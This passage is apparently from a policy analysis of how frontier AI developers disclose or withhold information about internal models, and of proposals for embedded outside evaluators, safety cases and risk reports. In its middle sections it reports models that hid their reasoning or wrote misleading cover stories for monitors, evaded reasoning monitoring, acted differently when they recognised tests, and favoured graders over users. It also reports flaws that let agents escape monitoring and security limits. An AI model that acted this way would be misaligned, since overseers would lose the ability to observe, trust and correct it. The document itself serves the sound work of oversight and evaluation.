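Now suppose that disclosing a level above 80 also brings scrutiny, such as inspections and lawsuits, which costs the company another 65. If all the companies above 80 stay silent, the silent group consists of those from 0 to t, whose average is t/2, and those from 80 to 100, whose average is 90. Investors can't tell them apart and value them all at

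(t × t/2 + 20 × 90) ÷ (t + 20)

A company at t is again indifferent, so this must equal t − 10. Multiplying out gives t² + 20t − 4,000 = 0, and t is about 54. Investors then value every silent company at about 44.

| Company's level | Value if it discloses | Value if it stays silent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 44 | Silence |
| 70 | 60 | 44 | Disclosure |
| 90 | 15 | 44 | Silence |
| 100 | 25 | 44 | Silence |

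Only companies with capability levels between about 54 and 80 disclose their internal advances. About 27% of the silent companies are above 80, so silence could now mean that a company is either weak or among the most capable.

The effect depends on how much scrutiny costs. If it costs less than about 46, every company above 20 would disclose. Between 46 and 60, either pattern could last, depending on what investors expect. If they took silence as a sign of weakness, the strongest companies would disclose. If they expected strong companies to hide, silence would hurt those companies less. Above 60, at least some of the strongest companies would hide whatever investors expected. Regulators could remove the incentive to hide by inspecting silent companies too, since the strongest would then face the same scrutiny whether or not they disclosed.

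### Advertising an unreleased model

Real companies can disclose some facts and withhold others. Mills (2026) writes in *AI employees sound alarm*, an Axios report, that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other mathematical results.

A proof comes close to the kind of disclosure Grossman and Milgrom had in mind, one that is easy to make and verify. Mathematicians can check it without access to the model, and competitors learn little from it about how the company trained the model. The prestige can also help the company attract investors and recruit researchers. But a proof shows only a minimum level of mathematical ability. Outsiders can't learn from it whether the model can break into computers or evade monitoring, which the company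 may prefer not to advertise.

Companies also disclose internal data to argue for regulation. In June, Anthropic used previously unreported figures to argue that AI was speeding up AI development. In November, OpenAI published its perplexity scores along with a proposal for common limits, which Altman called the most important thing the company had published in a while.

Critics questioned Anthropic's motives. On 1 June, the company announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration for a sale of shares, and three days later it warned about self-improving AI. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus thought that Anthropic did not want a pause and called its proposal "cost-free" rhetoric.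 His objection fits the theory, since a claim that requires no sacrifice and that outsiders cannot check is weak evidence. But he was objecting more to the proposal than to the data, and METR later found that Anthropic's progress had accelerated.

### Securities filings

Companies that sell shares to the public have a legal reason to disclose. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement misstates a material fact, or omits one that the rules require or that readers need to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Companies have more freedom to stay silent after they list their shares. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under the main rule against misleading statements, though they can sue over a half-truth. A listed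 company might therefore be able to keep quiet about a new internal model for some time, as long as the omission doesn't make its other statements misleading.

Anthropic's October filing ran to 335 pages, nearly a third of them about risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company acknowledged new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales, told CBS that such long lists are common. They protect a company from lawsuits, but a reader can't easily tell which risks are imminent. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down the danger, because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated the alignment of its models mostly as an ordinary business problem.

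An amended filing on 2 November gave more specific figures. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that in the quarter to 30 September the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic's figure for the previous quarter was eight times. If the two figures are comparable, daily code per engineer rose more than fivefold in three months, although the amount of code is a poor measure of progress. Anthropic also warned that it might very soon meet its definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI, based on internal estimates and expectations of future models.

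Prospective shareholders got a clearer warning than readers of the August risk report had. But Anthropic knew by then that METR was about to publish its findings, which came out three days later. Investors may also consider acceleration good news. In Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, Anthropic's business plan centers on using AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. The filings are therefore weak evidence of how open Anthropic would be about a discovery that could only alarm investors.

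### McCandlish's reasons for redacting

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish gave two reasons for removing so much from METR's report. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduced, he wrote that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right choice but said the company was still weighing the trade-off.

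The argument is reasonable for training methods, which a competitor could copy. It is weaker for the pace of improvement, because a rival that knows how fast Anthropic is improving still doesn't know how to do the same. METR said the redactions also limited how it could communicate its more detailed estimates of acceleration. Some of those estimates might have given away methods, but readers can't check. The company's commercial interest and its safety argument both favour redaction, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

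Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. He endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wanted legislators to see the full report. If Congress kept the report confidential, this would address much of McCandlish's concern, because legislators could judge the evidence without giving it to other developers.

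A company can also keep evidence from readers without redacting anything. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, Anthropic did not ask it to comment on any specific redactions. But the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and the company's monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had to send Anthropic more than two dozen questions about it.

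### Regulators, lawsuits and spies

Possible lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny are other reasons for secrecy. Anthropic acknowledged in its October filing that people might sue it over harm caused by its models, and an internal document describing a dangerous ability could become evidence in such a case. By the end of September, the Federal Trade Commission had also opened a broad investigation into safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

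Both companies also have to worry about theft. Anthropic warned investors that foreign governments might try to steal its secrets, and that spies might get jobs there under false identities. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions the recent arrest of a person suspected of bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI. A thief would gain much less from a description of what a model can do than from the model's weights, but could use the description to decide which model to steal.

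Companies may also withhold findings because they are unwelcome. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, citing WIRED, reports that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's economic harms, such as job losses. At least two employees reportedly quit over this, including Tom Cunningham, who now studies automated research at METR. The allegation concerns economic research, so it is only indirect evidence about how OpenAI treats test results for internal models.

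In practice, the companies have publicised achievements more readily than problems. OpenAI promoted an internal model's success in mathematics before it disclosed the GitHub incident, and Anthropic's public risk report in August left out how close the company was to its threshold. Real companies can advertise that they have a powerful model while withholding the facts most likely to bring scrutiny, whereas the most capable companies in the worked example hide completely.

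### What employees told Axios

On 24 November, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates told her that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and were difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

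An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model in order to improve security. According to Business Today's summary, one option under discussion is to sell the models' abilities through products for business, science and mathematics without releasing the full models.

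Two dozen sources are enough to show that such a debate exists, but not how widely employees share these fears, because Anthropic alone had about 5,300 staff at the end of September and worried employees are more likely than others to contact a reporter. Mills gave no test scores or dates for the hidden reasoning, so outsiders cannot judge how often it occurred. Still, the public learned that two leading developers might stop releasing their best models, which it would not have learned from the confidential summaries required by state law.

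### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It accused them of mishandling sensitive information, including in work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Korbak identified the organisation as METR. He had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and wrote that talking to METR was his job.

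*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, describes what led to the dismissals. On 1 September, the news site The Information claimed that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to an outside researcher to disappear.

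Balesni said that investigators identified Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR had contracted him to help analyse the Hugging Face records. The accusation that the researchers shared secrets "with METR" may therefore refer to their contact with him. He denies being The Information's source, and all three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

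In a note of 9 October, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the three researchers had violated clear policies and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they had described in their public letter. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. OpenAI has not publicly specified what information they mishandled.

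The researchers say they never received a written explanation. Korbak believes he lost his job because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a proposal on this subject with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says that almost a year earlier she had asked the company to remove that access, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself.

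Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, writes that most commentators outside OpenAI believed the researchers, given the company's record. In 2024, OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak that he disputed. Mowshowitz also accepts that an employer can have good legal and ethical reasons not to explain a dismissal publicly.

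Whoever is right, the dismissals could make staff more cautious with outside evaluators. Korbak said that former colleagues told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang as worrying that employees would be too frightened to tell auditors what was really happening. Nobody has measured this effect, but METR relies on interviews to learn what a company's records leave out.

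In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to set clear rules for working with outside safety organisations and to keep its promise to embed assessors in the company. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, and in November it reached agreements with four outside assessors. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to end such work, but these agreements show that it did not. Some employees were also still willing to talk to reporters, since Mills found her sources less than eight weeks after the dismissals. But a reporter has few ways to check an anonymous claim, while an auditor inside the company can compare it with the records. If employees talk to reporters because they are afraid to talk to auditors, the public will hear more warnings, backed by less evidence.

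### What whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, their superiors or a colleague with the power to investigate. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law's rules for frontier developers. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company.

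The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, so SB 53 would not protect an employee for talking to Axios. The three OpenAI researchers might rely on concerns they raised inside the company, but a court might decide that a design that makes models harder to monitor is not a specific and substantial danger. If they showed that protected reports had contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. To present that evidence, it would have to reveal to the court much of what it has kept private.

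Federal law mainly protects people who report wrongdoing that affects investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and can give them a share of the penalties. Anthropic's staff came under Sarbanes-Oxley when the company went public in November. These laws could help an employee who thinks the company has misled investors about a dangerous model, but not one who thinks it described the danger accurately and is going ahead anyway.

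The European Union's AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. In limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public interest, the directive also protects people who go public.

### When the company does not know

A company may also be silent because it has not noticed a change. According to Ynet's *אנת'רופיק מזהירה*, Anthropic conceded in its 2 November filing that it had previously failed to recognise a significant acceleration while it was happening, and might do so again. Anthropic did not say when this had happened or whether AI had caused it. Infobae explains that the data Anthropic uses to judge its pace arrive with a delay. METR's findings make the admission plausible, since the acceleration METR found seems to have started around October 2025, about six months before the first public estimates of it.

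Dye's theory covers this possibility. In the worked example, suppose that disclosure is free and brings no scrutiny, but that one company in four does not know its own level. Investors would value such a company at 50, the overall average. If the companies that know they are below t also stay silent, investors value silence at

(0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × t/100 × t/2) ÷ (0.25 + 0.75 × t/100)

Setting this equal to t gives t of about 33. Companies that know they are below 33 can then hide among those that don't know where they stand, which make up half of the silent companies and have nothing to conceal.

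A legal duty to disclose would not help with a company that does not know about its own internal advances, because it can report only what it has measured. Such a company would need to test its models more often and analyse the results faster. An outsider has to find out what the company knew and when to tell ignorance from concealment. METR could do this for Anthropic's August estimate only because it had read both the public and private versions of the risk report.

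## September to December 2026: ways to test inside the developer

Outsiders need access to a company's models, records and staff to find out what it knew about its internal models, and when. In autumn 2026, developers and evaluators proposed or tried several ways to provide that access, and for companies to test their own models earlier. These procedures differ in who runs the test, when it happens and what happens after a bad result.

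### Before staff use a model

A developer's safety staff can test a new model version before other employees use it for real work. If the results are bad, the company can keep the model in a closed research environment, train it further or let only a few people try it under close monitoring. Anthropic assessed the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview early enough that a bad result could still have kept the model away from the company's own code and computers. OpenAI's November rules also require a review before employees use a model for practical work.

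These reviews have a technical weakness because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models, but they were a poor guide to how often a model would misbehave outside them.

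OpenAI therefore combines fixed tests, observations from training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. Before internal use begins, the company has no record of how the model behaves at work, so a good result at this stage is a stronger reason for a small trial than for giving the model to everyone.

### Safety cases during training

A company can also test a model during training. In September 2026, OpenAI said that developers should need a safety case before continuing a frontier reinforcement-learning run. The developer would have to use evidence from the run so far to argue that continuing was safe. If the argument failed, the developer would have to stop or change the run.

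OpenAI already collects some of this evidence. During reinforcement learning, it tracks how often its monitoring flags misaligned behaviour at successive steps, and uses these signals to help decide whether to continue or modify the run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI in which, as reinforcement learning went on, models increasingly favoured what the grader preferred over what users had asked for. A single test early in the run would have understated this problem, which is a good reason to test repeatedly.

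Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out what a developer would need to show about scheming. It concentrates on subversion, in which a model tries to undermine the methods its developer uses to align or control it or its successors. To continue safely, the developer must be able to claim with confidence that:

- training did not reward subversion;
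- strong evaluations and red-teaming found no tendency towards it;
- no model attempted it during internal use;
- the developer would detect subversive reasoning.

The claim about internal use is only as good as the monitoring behind it. If a company monitors 100,000 work sessions and finds no attempt at subversion, it can be 95% confident that the true rate per session is below about

3 ÷ (100,000 × share of attempts that the monitoring catches)

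The limit is 3 in 100,000 if the monitoring catches every attempt, and 30 in 100,000 if it catches one in ten. The true rate could exceed even the higher limit if a scheming model acted only when it expected to escape notice.

The share may also fall from one model to the next. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitoring of its written reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra did in some tests. A developer would therefore have to measure the share again for each new model, and perhaps at several points in training.

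A safety case gives an earlier warning than any test of a finished model. But the company both writes and judges the case, while a large training run is on hold until it decides. The case would be more credible if someone outside the company could check the evidence.

### Risk reports on the whole company

Anthropic's policy has required its staff to write periodic Risk Reports since February 2026. Each report covers many models, so staff can consider safeguards and working practices that a test of one model would miss. A bad finding leads to action only if the policy calls for it, so work does not automatically stop. Under the policy, for example, Anthropic plans to strengthen security once AI makes two years of progress in one year.

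Outside review can add a good deal to developers' reports. METR, for example, compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In October, METR proposed a method for assessing the worst that a developer's AI agents could plausibly do. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR thought evaluators running their own experiments should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

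Periodic reports, like METR's four-company pilot, can miss a model that arrives just after one report and does months of work before the next. An evaluator who stays inside the company could examine a new model as soon as it appeared.

### The case for embedded evaluators

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why outsiders need to see more than a model's final checkpoint. Some of the worst harm could happen during internal use, for example if a model tried to corrupt its successor. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. And a model that recognises a test may hide how it would behave when it isn't being tested.

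Apollo proposes giving evaluators the same access as employees, so that they could read records of ordinary work, which has fewer signs of being a test, and ask staff what happened after an alert. Evaluators could also examine checkpoints saved long before the final one.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to pace the development of frontier AI, starting with embedded evaluators. Anthropic pledged to give them employee-level access, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the commitments but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions about development. It proposed that evaluators take each of the developer's safety claims, try to verify or disprove it, and report the result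 publicly.

OpenAI had already tried a small version between 21 July and 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also found a possible way for Codex agents to get past security limits and use all of a user's permissions. OpenAI told them it had since patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

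Two people found these flaws in three weeks, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. A test of the model alone would probably have missed them, because they were in the software around the model. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, more than two months after the work ended.

### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each of which has a different task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering them access to checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, depending on what each assessment needs.

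Apollo will examine the broadest question. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to check the four claims about subversion. They will have access to selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of what the company changed during training, and behaviour that OpenAI's monitoring flagged. Apollo will publish one report on what training encourages, and another on evaluations, internal use and whether OpenAI would detect subversion.

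METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitoring may have missed. Mowshowitz reports that METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this study is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. A broad survey could also have covered models that only a few employees use, like the main model in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on another study of the company's monitoring, but not on the study's scope.

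*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review in which Transluce will work on site at OpenAI to assess how well the company's evaluations detect behaviour such as deception, manipulation and cheating for reward. Transluce will not be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public would learn little from the review about the models that other outsiders cannot test. The two organisations plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would have access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions.

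Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. Goodfire could still find a problem early enough to change a run, but its role is closer to a technical adviser's than an auditor's.

### How much access the assessors get

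Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that critics think the agreements fall well short of the employee-like access Altman promised. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack, and Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, thought that only two of the four groups could talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

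Mother Jones also reports that OpenAI can approve the members of the assessors' teams in many cases. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons, or because providing it is technically infeasible. The magazine's publisher has sued OpenAI, but the assessors and OpenAI have also described the main restrictions the magazine reports.

The rule on staff conversations could keep important information from being published. If an employee told Apollo that a manager had ignored an alert, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it from other evidence, which would be harder without access to Slack. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but readers would not learn what the employee had reported.

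OpenAI can also ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions in the summer review of OpenAI's monitoring, although Wijk and colleagues could in their August report on Hugging Face.

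According to Mowshowitz, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could therefore show that a monitor works well without anyone checking whether OpenAI uses it whenever its policy requires. Mowshowitz still considered the four groups credible and their work valuable, especially since OpenAI had accepted it voluntarily.

### What the White House accord adds

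In late September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor what their AI systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, as NPR reports.

This promise extends the idea of outside assessment beyond the two companies that had pledged to embed evaluators, but it is voluntary, and the quoted wording commits companies to much less than employee-level access. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, so a company may be able to meet those commitments with a few short assessments of subjects it has helped to choose.

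More detailed standards exist. Miles Brundage, who previously led policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. AVERI has defined four levels of assurance for audits. If the accord specified one of these levels, outsiders could more easily tell a full audit from a narrow one. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports AVERI's view that a credible audit needs deep, secure access to non-public information. AVERI also points to the EU's Code of Practice, which already requires signatories to give qualified evaluators adequate access, information and time.

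Governments can also act after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. A lawsuit may make companies more careful with later models, but it comes too late to test the model that caused the harm.

### Using only released models for research

Brinton has proposed a simpler rule, under which developers would use only released models for their own research. Their researchers would then have no better model to work with than their customers have, and a company could not spend months building a successor with a model that nobody outside had seen.

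The rule could also push companies to release models too early. At present, a company that doubts a model's safety can withhold it from the public and still use it for research. Under Brinton's rule, each week the company delayed release would be a week without the model to speed up its research. If a model was too dangerous to sell, the company would have to choose between releasing it anyway and doing without it, even for safety research.

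Much would depend on what counts as a release. A company might sell access to one friendly customer at a very high price, or release a heavily restricted version while its researchers use the same model without safeguards. It could also give its own researchers far more computing power than any customer could afford. Lawmakers could require the public and internal versions to be identical, but that would either put the unrestricted version on the market or take it away from researchers who need it for safety tests.

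The rule would also need an exception for testing, because a company has to run a model before it can decide whether to release it. The Hugging Face attack happened during such a test. The rule would not necessarily slow the software feedback loop either. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first public model to meet the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. Because OpenAI released it, the company's researchers could have used it without breaking the rule.

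A milder version would require a model to pass the usual release tests before anyone used it for research, whether or not the company then released it. This would keep most of the protection without rewarding a risky release. METR and Apollo had wanted tests before internal use since 2025, and this would be a stricter form of them.

### The proposals compared

The ratings in this table are judgements about how each procedure would work under the terms and laws of late 2026.

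| Procedure | Stage covered | Independence | Speed | Cost | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before internal use | Before wide use by staff | Low: the developer tests its own model | Days to weeks, but before use begins | Moderate: delays each new model | Mostly company policy |
| Safety cases for training runs | During training | Low, unless outsiders review the case | Potentially the earliest warning | High if a large run has to wait | Mostly company policy |
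| Periodic risk reports | Internal and public use | Low to medium, depending on outside review | A report every few months | Moderate: mainly staff time | Mostly company policy |
| Embedded evaluators | Training and internal use | Medium: the developer controls access | Potentially fast, but current pilots take weeks or months | High: needs scarce experts | Contract |
| White House accord | Company safety practices | Depends on the auditor's terms | Depends on the audit | Depends on the audit | None: voluntary |
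| Research with released models only | All research use before release | Low: the developer decides when to release | Immediate, if companies comply | Very high: research waits for release | Needs a new law and a precise definition |

California's law requires a large developer to follow any procedure it includes in its published safety framework, which makes the company-run procedures somewhat more enforceable than they look.

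### Leaks and dependence

Companies worry that embedded evaluators could take secrets to competitors, and the risk is real because evaluators such as METR, unlike ordinary employees, work with several rival companies. In the summer, OpenAI limited this risk by having someone accompany the evaluators and giving them devices that never left its premises. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cool-off periods.

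These measures control what evaluators can take with them, so they weaken the case for limiting what evaluators can read. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, so adding six evaluators with the same access would increase the number of insiders by about 0.1%. Companies could still withhold a few details, such as an unpublished training method, without blocking evaluators from incident reports or ordinary conversations with staff.

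Evaluators may also depend too much on the companies they assess. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but that companies have provided access and free tokens. METR lists its assessments of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from 2023 to September 2026 as partnerships, while those without company involvement covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR did not need permission from DeepSeek and Qwen because they publish weights that anyone can download, but an evaluator cannot examine a closed internal model without the developer's permission.

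An assessor can also depend on a developer as a potential buyer. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor that might later sell itself to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

Refusing payment removes only part of this pressure. A regulator could remove more of it by choosing the evaluators and setting the same minimum terms for every company. Until then, the right to announce that a company has refused access gives evaluators some leverage, because a public refusal harms the company more than a private one.

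### Too few evaluators, and too little time

In October, Anthropic gave METR employee-level access for six researchers. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people were too few to audit a leading AI company. He said they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would leave some areas unexamined. He contrasted them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks, a comparison Anthropic itself had made.

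A team of six, each reading 50 records of agents' work a day, would read 25,500 records in four months (85 working days). If they picked the records at random and recognised the behaviour they were looking for, they would see one that occurs in one record in a thousand about 25 times. They would have only about a 2.5% chance of seeing one that occurs in one record in a million, yet a large company's agents could produce enough records for such rare behaviour to happen often.

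Evaluators can search more widely with AI, but the AI's analysis was often unreliable in the Hugging Face investigation. Testing is also expensive. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, reports that testing several agents on one hacking benchmark, ExploitBench, cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits, not counting engineers' time. A small team will probably do better by testing a few important safety claims thoroughly than by trying to review everything.

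Tests can also take longer than the developer is willing to wait. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 before its release, OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in the model's safeguards, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. This problem could occur more often during training, because a checkpoint may be out of date before evaluators finish testing it.

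Embedded evaluators could save some of this time by preparing their tools in advance and learning the company's systems once. Automatic tools could monitor the run continuously, leaving people to investigate unusual results. For slower tests, the company could agree to pause training or internal use at a set point until the evaluators finish. Without such an agreement, the evaluators might find a serious problem in a checkpoint after the company had already used it to train the next one.
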